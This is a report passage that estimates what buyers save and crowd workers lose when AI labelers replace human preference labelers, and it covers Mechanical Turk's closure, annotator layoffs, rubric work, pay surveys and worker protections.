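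AI labelers now often write longer reasoning. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had an open model judge pairs of summaries, and their token counts work out to about 676 written tokens per judgment. The next table applies the late-2026 list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* to both lengths. It assumes that newer models split the text into the same number of tokens.

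| Labeler | Per label, 61 tokens | 92,000 labels | Per label, 676 tokens | 92,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.018 | $1,670 | $0.067 | $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.009 | $840 | $0.034 | $3,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0045 | $420 | $0.017 | $1,550 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0002 | $21 | $0.0008 | $77 |

A top model that reasons at length therefore costs about as much per label as Lee and colleagues estimated for GPT-4. Anthropic halves these prices for batches of requests that don't need immediate answers, but collecting repeated judgments raises the cost. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes on each pair. Judging the summaries cost $2,112, while generating all the posts and summaries cost less than $13.

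### The price of a human label

The $0.67 is based on a Google Cloud labeling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and an average length of 304 words for a post and its two summaries.

Most of the recent prices are higher. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, which they derived from the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid crowd workers for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. That figure includes the work of trying to provoke a model into harmful answers as well as comparing them. At the low end, Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair at Skywork, where a comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes.

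Much of this spread comes from the time each judgment takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult prompt. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, paid workers on Prolific £9 an hour (about $12) and paid the platform a further third in fees. At those rates, a 419-second comparison would cost $1.86, whereas a label for a single TikTok comment cost $0.083.

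Buyers also pay for labels they never use. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as a small one. He expects the buyer to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. If a buyer discards a fifth of the labels, a price of $0.67 per label becomes $0.84 per usable label.

### The buyer's bill

The buyer still needs some human labels after the switch. A replacement test with 100 pairs and three labels per pair takes 300 labels, or 0.3% of the original work. Two-way choices need a larger test, so this estimate includes 600 labels for the test, plus an assumed 3,000 for an audit of specific errors. The final evaluation is modeled on Google's, which used about 2,000 ratings per task, and each rating is assumed to cost as much as a training label.

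| Item | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 92,000 training comparisons | $61,640 | $6,200 |
| Replacement test, 600 human labels | – | $400 |
| Error audit, 3,000 human labels | – | $2,010 |
| Final evaluation, 2,000 human ratings | $1,340 | $1,340 |
| Total | $62,980 | $9,950 |

The buyer saves about $53,000, or 84%. Since people still supply 3,600 labels for the test and the audit, the general formula is:

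saving = 88,400 × price of a human label − bill for AI labels

The saving depends far more on the price of human labels than on the choice of model. At $1.30 per human label, the saving doubles to about $109,000, and at $0.10 it shrinks to about $2,600. Switching from the most expensive AI labeler in the table to the cheapest adds only $6,100 to the saving. For small projects, the test and the audit can cost more than the switch saves. At $0.67 per human label and $0.067 per AI label, the buyer breaks even at about 4,000 comparisons.

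The bill leaves out staff time. Lee and colleagues' estimate likewise excludes training the annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeler.

### The workers' loss

The same 88,400 labels can be followed to the people who would have given them:

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending withdrawn | $59,200 | $0.67 per label, the 2023 price |
| Platform's share | $14,800 | Assumes a quarter of the total, as in the TikTok study |
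| Workers' lost pay | $44,400 | The remainder |
| Paid hours lost | 3,680 | Assumes 150 seconds per comparison |
| Pay from other tasks | $22,200 | Assumes workers refill half of the hours at the same rate |
| Net loss | $22,200 | Lost pay minus pay from other tasks |

The buyer's saving is larger than the workers' loss because part of the money used to go to the platform. Workers would lose more than the buyer saves only if the AI labels cost more than the platform's fee. Contractors that supply large AI developers may keep a different share. If a contractor kept half, workers would lose less, $29,600 before counting earnings from other tasks, because less of the money was reaching them.

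The number of hours workers would lose is uncertain. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had annotators read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rate them on six dimensions. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest. The Reddit material is much shorter, but OpenAI's labelers also wrote down how they understood each summary before they saw the post. If each comparison takes 150 seconds, the lost work paid about $12 an hour, the same as in the TikTok study. At the fastest annotator's pace, workers would lose 2,650 hours at $16.75 an hour. At the slowest annotator's pace, they would lose 10,290 hours at $4.32 an hour, which suggests that $0.67 is too low a price for long comparisons.

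Stiennon and colleagues paid OpenAI's labelers by the hour and also paid them for training. Many platform workers aren't paid for the time they spend looking for their next task. If a worker spends 15 minutes looking for every paid hour, a wage of $12 an hour is really $9.60. Wang and colleagues report that Translated, one of the suppliers of NVIDIA's annotators, limits sign-ups and matches people with jobs to reduce this unpaid time. When a large buyer leaves a platform, everyone probably spends longer looking, because the workers are competing for fewer tasks.

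The assumption that workers refill half of their lost hours may therefore be too optimistic for workers as a group. A displaced annotator who takes a transcription task may be taking it from another worker, who then bears the loss instead. The effect on each person also depends on how the work was divided. A loss of $44,400 is about $890 each for 50 regular annotators but $44 each for 1,000 occasional ones.

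Workers can lose hours even when the buyer keeps human annotators. In the study with 419-second comparisons, annotators also tried marking the passages they liked and disliked, and a model rewrote the disliked ones. This took 455 seconds but produced an average of 10.4 preference pairs instead of one. Collecting 92,000 pairs this way would take about 1,100 hours of human work instead of 10,700, although, according to the paper, the pairs may not all be equally useful for training.

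### Income in the ethics statements

In their impact statement, Lee and colleagues discuss the risks that an AI labeler passes its biases on to the trained model and that cheaper training helps people who want to misuse it. The statement does not mention annotators' income.

Some papers on AI labeling discuss its effects on workers, including the critique of AI judges by Chehbouni and colleagues. *CrowdAgent* (2025), which describes a system for dividing labeling between people and models, warns that automation could make annotators redundant and widen social and economic disparities. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) advises against replacing annotators completely, partly because this could harm the economy and worsen the exploitation of workers.

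*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) acknowledges that crowd workers depend on platforms for income and expresses hope that workers will use language models to become more efficient. Working faster raises hourly pay only if buyers keep paying the same price per task. A buyer who would accept a model's judgment can also get one directly from the model for a few cents or less.

These statements describe lost income as a risk but include no figure for it, so readers can't use them to compare the loss with what the buyer saves.

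### Whether cheaper labels could create more work

Cheaper labels could lead buyers to train more models, and each new model might need some human work. The condition for people to end up with more work than before is:

growth in the number of projects × share of labels that people still give > 1

In the worked example, each project used 94,000 human labels before the switch, including those for the final evaluation, and 5,600 after it, or 6% as many. Buyers would have to run almost 17 times as many projects to order the same number of human labels. Even if they spent the whole saving on more projects, the $62,980 that one project originally cost would pay for only 6.3 projects with AI labels, which together would use 38% as many human labels as before.

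A cheaper AI labeler changes this result. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the AI labels cost $77 and nearly all of the remaining bill is for people. The original budget would then pay for 16 projects, using about 98% as many human labels as before. Human work would grow beyond its old level only if buyers also increased their total spending. Workers' income could recover with a smaller increase if the remaining labels paid better.

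All of this depends on buyers spending the savings on more projects and paying for new human labels in each one, and neither is certain. A company can spend the money on computing power, reuse one replacement test for several projects, or let a model do the final evaluation. Banerjee and colleagues used an AI judge for the final evaluation, and two of the researchers labeled the 50 comparisons per task used to check it.

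Humans supplied a small share of the labels in Skywork's project, but that was still a lot of work. Liu and colleagues report 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, about as many as in OpenAI's summary dataset. But fewer than 20 annotators did this work, and nobody knows how many human labels Skywork would have bought if AI labels had not existed.

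The same uncertainty makes it wrong to count every AI label as a lost human one. At $0.67 each, human labels for Skywork's 26 million training pairs would have cost over $17 million, and the company might never have bought them. Lambert notes that many new teams use AI feedback to avoid the trouble of collecting human data. Without it, some of those teams would have done no preference training, so their AI labels took no work from annotators.

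Demand for human labels could also return as projects grow. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar idea by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human data or synthetic data, at equal budgets. For the synthetic data, models wrote the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and one model's win rate on helpfulness then fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data from HelpSteer3 helped little at those budgets, but the models kept improving as spending rose, and at $13,000 two of the three beat their best results with synthetic data.

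For summaries, human data still produced worse results than synthetic data even at $13,000. Splitting that budget between the two generally did worse than spending it all on the better source, so a larger budget does not automatically justify adding human labels. The synthetic data came from an 8-billion-parameter model. A stronger model might keep improving the results at higher budgets, which would weaken the case for returning to human labels.

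## Judging how much crowd work has gone, and why

The worked example with 92,000 comparisons shows what workers would lose if one buyer switched to AI labelers. Measuring what they have actually lost requires records of the work from before and after buyers switched, and a way to separate the effect of AI labelers from other changes in crowd work during the same years.

### What the evidence would have to contain

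Judging how much crowd work has gone, and why, would require monthly records of how many preference comparisons buyers paid people to make, how many hours these took and what the workers earned. The records would have to list other kinds of task separately and give the date each buyer started using an AI labeler. They would also have to follow the same workers across platforms, since a worker who switches platforms looks like a loss in the first platform's figures.

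A simple comparison of before and after could still mislead. Suppose the records showed these (invented) monthly hours of paid preference labeling:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers that switched to an AI labeler | 10,000 | 4,000 | −6,000 |
| Buyers that did not switch | 10,000 | 8,000 | −2,000 |

Buyers that switched to AI labelers cut 6,000 hours of crowd work, while buyers that didn't switch cut 2,000. If both groups would have cut the same number of hours without the switch, AI labelers account for only 4,000 of the 6,000 hours. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

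The method depends on that "if", which researchers usually check by looking at whether the two groups followed the same trend in the months before the switch. A buyer that switches because its budget is shrinking would fail this check, because it would probably have cut human labeling anyway. Workers who lose their tasks can also distort the comparison by looking for work with the buyers that did not switch. The extra competition may push down earnings there too, and the gap between the two groups would then understate the loss.

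No published study has established how much crowd work in preference labeling has gone, or why. The public evidence consists of the closure of one large marketplace, a few reported layoffs and some studies of other kinds of online work.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace where businesses and researchers, known as requesters, could post small tasks for people to do online. The tasks included labeling data, transcribing recordings and answering surveys. Most paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

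Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on July 30, 2026, and wrote on the site that the change would not affect existing users. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) adds that Mechanical Turk would get no new features, and that Amazon closed two related labeling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, to new customers on the same date.

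News of Mechanical Turk's full closure broke on August 25. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes how workers found out. Kauffman had worked on the platform full time and later became an organizer at Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. Amazon put up a banner, but only a fraction of workers and requesters saw it, and most of the workers Kauffman encountered heard the news from each other. Amazon's email arrived on August 27, about a month before the closing date.

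Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject finished tasks, and Amazon approved the rest automatically. Workers originally had until October 30 to check their payment settings, but on November 12 Amazon extended that deadline to November 30.

Amazon has not explained the decision. The banner said only that the company had "made the decision to close" the service after "an assessment". The Next Web suggests as a reason that the platform existed because some jobs were easy for people and hard for machines, and that this gap has closed. That may be right, but it is the outlet's interpretation, not Amazon's.

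Krista Pawloski, who started working on MTurk in 2008 and also became an organizer at Turkopticon, describes a long decline. She told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into improving the platform while rivals appeared, and that many workers had moved to those rivals. After the closure, she wrote in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years". Both accounts count as one piece of testimony because they come from the same person, though she spent years helping other workers with the platform's problems.

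There are other signs of neglect. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024) reports that a suspected payments glitch locked hundreds of workers out of their accounts in May 2024. When Amazon announced the closure, the copyright line on the website still ended in 2018. But we can't tell from this neglect whether requesters left because Amazon had stopped investing, or the reverse.

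### How many people the closure affected

News reports often mention 500,000 workers, a figure from Amazon's product documentation, which gives no recent count. Kauffman describes it as the number who had once signed up, so it includes people who tried a few tasks years ago and never came back. Amazon has not said how many workers were still active, so far fewer than 500,000 people may have lost income because of the closure.

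There is also no breakdown of the tasks. Pawloski remembers tagging photos, recording voice commands, moderating disturbing images and marking brick kilns in satellite pictures. According to The Next Web, insurance and travel companies were still relying on the platform for data work in August. None of this is preference labeling, though some requesters probably did collect preference labels on Mechanical Turk. Nobody has published what share of the work those labels made up.

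Little is known about what the workers did next. *‘Losing a piece of my life’* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a wave of nostalgia and anxiety on their online forums. Pawloski heard from dozens of workers and names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as the platforms that had taken a growing share of the market. Many of those who moved did so before the closure, and Turkopticon had already begun supporting workers on other platforms.

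The loss therefore varied widely between workers. A worker who had moved most of their hours to Prolific by 2025 may have lost very little in September 2026. Others still did the work more or less full time and lost their main source of tasks with five weeks' warning. Without earnings records from several platforms, researchers can't tell how many workers were in each position, or how many found new work.

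### Layoffs of annotators

Layoffs leave a clearer trace than a marketplace that slowly empties, because the employer usually announces a number and a reason. Reporters have described three large cuts:

| Employer | Date | Reported cuts | Who lost their jobs | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | September 2025 | At least 500 | Mostly generalist tutors | A shift to specialists |
| GlobalLogic and subcontractors, working for Google | August 2025 | More than 200 | "Super raters", many with advanced degrees | A project was winding down |
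| Sama, in Nairobi | April 2026 | 1,108 | Mostly staff on one program for Meta | Meta ended the contract |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its annotators tutors. They sort and explain the data used to train its chatbot, Grok. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025) quotes an internal message that Business Insider had seen, in which the company wrote that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The cut removed about a third of the team. Staff learned of it by email on a Friday evening, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, and the company reportedly said it would pay them until their contracts ended on November 30.

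The next day, xAI announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the company had added about 700 people to the annotation team since February. If 500 people were a third of the team, it had roughly 800 members in February, 1,500 before the cut and 1,000 after it. So even after the layoffs, xAI probably employed more annotators than it had in February.

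It is not clear how many specialists xAI then hired. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that the company had paused recruiting specialists to train Grok. If so, a company's shift to hiring experts can stall within a year, and the experts' jobs may not make up for the ones that generalists lost.

The cuts at Google's contractors affected a different group. Goreja (2025), summarizing a WIRED investigation, describes workers who rated, rewrote and tested responses from the Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. They worked for outside companies, mainly GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company. *Google Cuts Over 200 AI Contractors Amid Project Ramp-Down* (Sharma, 2025) reports at least two rounds of layoffs in August 2025, with very little notice.

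This case offers the most direct evidence of automation. WIRED saw internal documents that indicated efforts to automate the rating using data from the human raters, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*. Some raters feared they had trained their own replacement. But the documents show only a plan, and it is not known whether the automated system was doing the work when the raters lost their jobs.

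The same workers were also in a dispute over pay and conditions. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* presents the cuts as a response to that dispute. At least two former contractors complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases, that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for organizing or speaking up. The dispute was at least six months old by then. Fortune (2025) reported in February that GlobalLogic had introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after a team leader circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. Automation, a shrinking project, retaliation or some combination of these could explain the layoffs. For example, a company already reducing a team might choose the organizers first.

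The outsourcing company Sama gave notice in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people at its office in Nairobi, Kenya. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta had ended a major contract and that Sama had tried to keep the work. The report does not mention AI replacing the staff, or explain why Meta left or whether another contractor took over. By November, Sama was closing down, and *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a letter telling creditors that the company would liquidate.

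The three cuts add up to more than 1,800 jobs, but the amount of work lost to AI feedback could be lower or higher. AI feedback was not among the reported reasons for any of the cuts. The total also covers only workers who had employers or contracts, whose dismissals reporters could count, while crowd workers can lose tasks without any layoff.

### What freelance markets can and cannot show

Researchers have produced causal estimates for some related kinds of online work. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied Upwork, the freelance marketplace where OpenAI found some of its InstructGPT labelers. They used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT could easily affect, such as proofreading and copy-editing, with freelancers in less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT's release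 in November 2022. The exposed freelancers' monthly jobs fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5% relative to the others, and having a strong record did not protect them.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, looked at job posts instead of individual freelancers. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work on a large freelance platform had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. If posts for the manual work had risen by 10%, for example, a 21% relative fall would mean that posts for writing and coding had fallen by only about 13%.

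These studies show that language models can reduce demand for online work within months, and that researchers can measure the effect when they have a platform's records. But the studies' percentages can't be applied directly to preference labeling.

ChatGPT was mainly a substitute for proofreaders, and its release date is known. Its release had two opposite effects on demand for preference annotators. It showed developers how well preference training worked, which gave more companies a reason to buy labels, but it also gave them a model that could produce labels. Comparing labeling before and after November 2022 would mix the two effects. The relevant date is when each developer started using an AI labeler, which developers rarely publish.

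Demirci and colleagues counted data and office work among the less exposed jobs. That made sense for their question, but it put work resembling crowd labeling in the comparison group. If AI was reducing demand for that work too, the 21% understates the effect on writing and coding, and the study cannot measure the effect on labeling at all.

Finally, developers that buy labels through a supplier don't advertise the tasks on an open job board, so even complete data from a freelance marketplace would miss this work. Posts there could fall just because buyers had moved to suppliers.

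### Separating the causes

AI feedback is one of at least six possible explanations for lost crowd work. With good records, researchers could often distinguish them, because each should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| AI feedback | Human comparisons fall at each buyer when it adopts an AI labeler, but not at other buyers |
| Rewards that a program can check | Comparisons of mathematics and coding answers fall, while comparisons of tone and taste hold steady |
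| Distrust of crowd data | Work moves from open platforms to suppliers that vet their workers |
| Competing platforms | Hours fall on one platform and rise on others |
| A turn to experts | At the same buyer, generalists' hours fall and experts' hours rise |
| Ended contracts | Work stops suddenly at one contractor and may reappear at another |

There is good evidence that AI labelers do work that people used to do. The clearest case is from 2022, when Anthropic switched from crowd workers to a language model for judgments of harmlessness. Because the buyer and the kind of judgment stayed the same, at least some of the model's labels probably replaced human ones. The effect on the workers' hours is unknown, because Anthropic still used human labels for helpfulness.

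Evidence that one project replaced human labels with AI labels also doesn't show how much work has been lost across the industry, because some developers that use AI labels would never have paid for human ones. No study has estimated how many hours or how much income crowd workers have lost to AI feedback.

When a program can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones, as with DeepSeek's rules and test cases, the developer needs neither a person nor an AI labeler to choose between them. This may have removed some comparisons of technical answers, but it is a weaker explanation for a loss of comparisons about tone or taste. It could still reduce those indirectly if developers shift spending from tone to mathematics and coding. Nobody has published figures on either effect.

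**Distrust of crowd data.** Some crowd workers use chatbots to do their tasks, so buyers have reason to doubt the results. The Next Web's account of the closure mentions the 2023 study of this practice on Mechanical Turk, but that study did not examine whether any buyers had left as a result. If distrust did drive buyers away, AI contributed to the loss of crowd work, but not by giving feedback. Those buyers may have hired other people for the work instead.

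Competition from other platforms is the best-supported explanation for Mechanical Turk's decline. Pawloski describes workers moving to rivals over several years, and The Next Web reports that the market for labeled data grew while Mechanical Turk declined, although it gives no figures. Much of the work that left Mechanical Turk may therefore still exist elsewhere, so the platform's closure does not show how much crowd work has been lost. Workers whom the new platforms do not accept still lose access to that work.

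One explanation for the job losses is that developers now want experts instead of generalists. xAI gave this as its reason, and its recruitment drive is consistent with it. The Google case is evidence against it, since many of the people who lost their jobs there had advanced degrees. The turn to experts may also be a result of AI feedback, because a developer may stop needing generalists once a model can handle everyday comparisons and only the difficult ones are left for people. It is unclear from the parts of xAI's message that reporters quoted whether a model took over the generalists' work, other people took it over, or the company stopped doing it.

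Meta's contract with Sama ended, but that alone doesn't show why. Meta could have ended it to save money, use another supplier, avoid bad publicity or automate the work, and each reason would mean something different for workers. If another contractor hired people to do the same tasks, the work moved and the total amount may not have changed. Sama blamed its liquidation on lawsuits, a cause unrelated to how developers collect preference labels.

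Competition and neglect are the most likely reasons for Mechanical Turk's decline, although Amazon has not confirmed this. AI feedback probably led some developers to buy fewer human labels for each model. It is unknown whether crowd workers as a group do less preference labeling now than in 2022, because growth in the number of projects could have offset the drop in labels per project.

Some of the missing evidence may soon be harder to get, because Amazon will keep Mechanical Turk transaction histories available only until January 28, 2027. If enough workers download theirs before then and share them, researchers could reconstruct how earnings on the platform changed. They would still need the workers' income from other platforms and a record of which tasks were preference comparisons.

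## The paid human work that remains, its terms and its protection

Developers still pay people to judge responses, but many of the newer jobs involve writing down how a model should judge them. In a typical project, contractors write a prompt that a user might send, an ideal answer, and a rubric listing what a good answer needs. Other contractors review the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

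### From choosing an answer to writing the criteria

Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit. This table sets the old comparison task beside a rubric task for the same prompt, with invented criteria:

| | Comparison task | Rubric task |
|---|---|---|
| The worker receives | The prompt and two letters | The prompt and instructions for writing a rubric |
| The worker does | Reads both letters and picks one | Looks up the law, writes a model letter and lists what any good letter needs |
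| The worker returns | "Letter A" | The model letter, and criteria such as: gives the amount and date of the deposit (2 points), states the correct legal deadline (5), makes no empty threats (3) |
| Time | Seconds to minutes | Often several hours |
| The buyer can use it for | One pair of letters | Any number of letters that answer the prompt |

The last row shows why a buyer will pay for hours of work on a single prompt. In the Autorubric experiment, a model used each rubric to score about 40 responses. Forty responses form 780 pairs. Comparing them all by hand, at 150 seconds a pair, would take more than 32 hours, although no buyer would order every pair.

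Some buyers want rubrics only for prompts that their model can't yet handle, so contractors first have to find a request that makes it fail. This gets harder as the model improves. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to barely one before the project ended, and had found no new work five months later.

Expert review is closer to the old comparison work. According to Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, AI companies hire journalists to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured. People also check AI labelers, but in the earlier example of 92,000 comparisons, these checks and the final evaluation together used only 6% as many human labels as before the switch.

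### What the work pays

Pay depends heavily on the worker's profession. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit people to produce training data, pay some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour. Advisor Perspectives reports that a few people earn $1,000 an hour, while Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts pay for specialists at $150 an hour or more. One advertisement offered copywriters work through Mercor from $45 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that US data workers earned a median of $15 an hour. Crowd workers on Prolific who labeled TikTok comments for researchers earned about $12 an hour.

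The top rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $150 an hour, that is 53 minutes of work, so the average contractor either earns far less per hour or works less than an hour a day.

Mercor's spending has grown quickly. In November 2025 it was paying out just over $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. The increase shows rising demand for the kinds of work Mercor sells, but it doesn't show how much of the money goes to people who used to compare chatbot responses.

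These figures mainly describe workers in the United States, so they don't show what the same task pays in Kenya or Egypt. Work that needs no local knowledge can move to wherever people accept lower pay. Glenn Danas, a lawyer at a firm that is suing Mercor and several other data companies, argues that this leaves annotators in a weaker position than Uber drivers, who have to be present in a city.

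### Projects that stop without notice

The work is insecure even for people with degrees and good hourly rates. One contractor joined a rubric project that Mercor paused two days later and canceled within days. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, after telling them it would run until the end of the year. It then invited them to do the same job on a new project for $16 an hour, 24% less. A pay cut on one project does not establish that the price of labeling has fallen across the industry.

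On Surge AI's platform, DataAnnotation, workers sometimes log in to find no tasks and no explanation. They call this the "dash of death".

The way developers buy data explains part of this. A developer orders a batch, trains a model on it, checks whether the model has improved, then decides what to order next. The supplier may not know whether another order is coming, and because it doesn't pay contractors while they wait, it can keep far more of them available than it needs. Mercor's spokesperson has said projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

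### Two surveys of American annotators

Two surveys describe the people who do this work very differently. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed data workers employed by contractors for large technology companies. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) covers people on Outlier, a Scale AI platform. Scale AI commissioned that study, as it states in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), and Oxford Economics consulted the company on the survey design.

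| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Oxford Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 160 surveyed and 15 interviewed | 914 surveyed in October 2025 |
| Weekly hours | Median of 29 paid hours | 54% worked under 20 hours |
| Money | 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 25% relied on public assistance | 87% used the income for living costs, and 48% added to their savings |
| Other findings | 23% had health insurance from their employer | 84% had at least a bachelor's degree |

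The difference in hours suggests the surveys reached different groups. People who depend on annotation for most of their income have more to lose from a bad week than people who do it for a few hours in the evening. A union may also hear more from workers with grievances, while a survey of a platform's current users leaves out workers the platform has dropped. These differences matter more than sampling error, which would be about 8 points for the smaller survey and 3 for the larger one if both samples were random.

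Scale AI argues that annotation provides supplementary income, relying mainly on the finding that 94% of the Outlier respondents had other work, studies or caregiving duties. The detailed answers give this argument less support, since only half of the respondents had a full-time job, a part-time job or their own business. The 94% also includes 3% who were retired and 16% who did only other freelance work and were looking for a job. For the job seekers, annotation may be one unstable source of income among several.

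In the union study, about two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours a week and waits another eight without pay averages $11.76 per hour at the computer. The study's annual figure of $22,620 assumes 52 weeks of work, but workers may work fewer if a project is canceled.

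Both surveys questioned people who still had work, so neither measures what happened to those who lost it. Oxford Economics asked annotators what they would do if the work became unavailable, and 93% said they would look for other income, 39% would cut their spending, 16% would use up savings and 13% would take on debt.

### Whether a displaced crowd worker can move up

Annotators on Outlier were twice as likely as the average US worker to have a bachelor's degree, but 16% didn't have one. These figures cover only people Outlier accepted, and they don't show how many applicants it rejected or what kinds of tasks people without degrees received.

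A former comparison worker may already have many of the skills the remaining work requires. When Oxford Economics asked annotators which skills mattered most, 94% named attention to detail and 88% named the ability to follow complex instructions, both of which comparison work requires. Only 39% named subject expertise. The largest fields were language and creative writing, and another 13% of respondents worked mainly on generalist projects. 3% worked mainly on rubric projects, although people in other fields may also write rubrics.

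Getting accepted to a project can be harder than doing the work. Mercor screens applicants with AI-run video interviews, which cost it little, so it has no reason to limit how many people apply. One contractor applied for dozens of its projects and was accepted to three.

Workers who speak French or Swahili, for example, can have an advantage if a developer pays people to check how well an AI labeler works in those languages. In the Outlier survey, 84% of respondents had English as their primary language, which is unsurprising in the United States and is weak evidence about opportunities elsewhere.

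A worker's country matters most for professional work. A highly qualified Kenyan lawyer may still be unable to write a rubric on Californian tenancy law. If developers mainly want American or European expertise, the best-paid projects will stay in the United States and Europe, while generalist tasks can go to the cheapest place with suitable workers.

Even if every displaced worker qualified for expert work, there might not be enough hours for them all. In the earlier example, workers lost $44,400 in pay for 3,680 hours of work, at about $12 an hour. If the buyer spent the same amount on experts at $150 an hour, it would get 296 hours, or 8% as many, so most of the lost work would not be replaced.

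### Notice, pay and ratings

A self-employed annotator with the median pay and hours in the union study would earn $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or $435 a week. If the buyer switched to an AI labeler, the platform could leave the annotator's account open but have no more tasks to offer. Rules against unpaid wages or unfair bans would not help if the platform had paid for all the finished work and had not banned anyone.

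Notice and severance would help most directly. Four weeks' paid notice would give this worker $1,740 and a month to look for something else. It is hard to say who owes it, because the buyer chooses to switch but the platform knows who did the work. A large job may also have gone to so many people that each loses very little. A rule could, for example, cover workers who have earned at least $100 a week from the same buyer for three months. The platform could check this in its records, and the buyer could pay.

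A minimum pay rate cannot help workers once their tasks have stopped, although it could raise their pay if they move to another generalist project. For comparisons, it would probably do little to make buyers replace people sooner, which is a common worry. At 150 seconds per comparison, raising pay from $12 to $15 an hour adds 12.5 cents to the cost of a label. An AI label costs less than seven cents in total, so a buyer that trusts the AI labeler already has a strong reason to switch.

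A portable rating would let workers show a new platform how accurate their past labels were. This could shorten the search for work, but only if the new platform trusts the rating and still buys similar labels. Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. One Mercor agreement lets contractors describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve a leading lab's models, so a worker with two years of good reviews may have little to show a new client.

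### Organizing before and after the switch

Workers have the most bargaining power while the buyer still needs them. A union can then demand notice, severance or retraining in return for continued work. Once the AI labeler is running, a strike by the annotators it replaced puts little pressure on the buyer.

An organization such as Turkopticon can still help afterwards by telling workers where work is available and which platforms pay reliably. Kenyan annotators have formed the Data Labelers Association, and workers in one city can meet more easily than crowd workers scattered around the world.

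Secrecy and competition make it difficult for contractors to organize. They often don't know which company they are working for, and their agreements may stop them from telling even colleagues if they find out. If they demand better terms, the supplier can recruit somewhere else. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests union-like organizations that collectively own the data their members produce, so that companies can't play one worker off against another. This could work for experts whose knowledge is scarce, but it would be harder for people doing everyday comparisons, because a buyer that rejects their terms can use a model instead.

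### The EU directive

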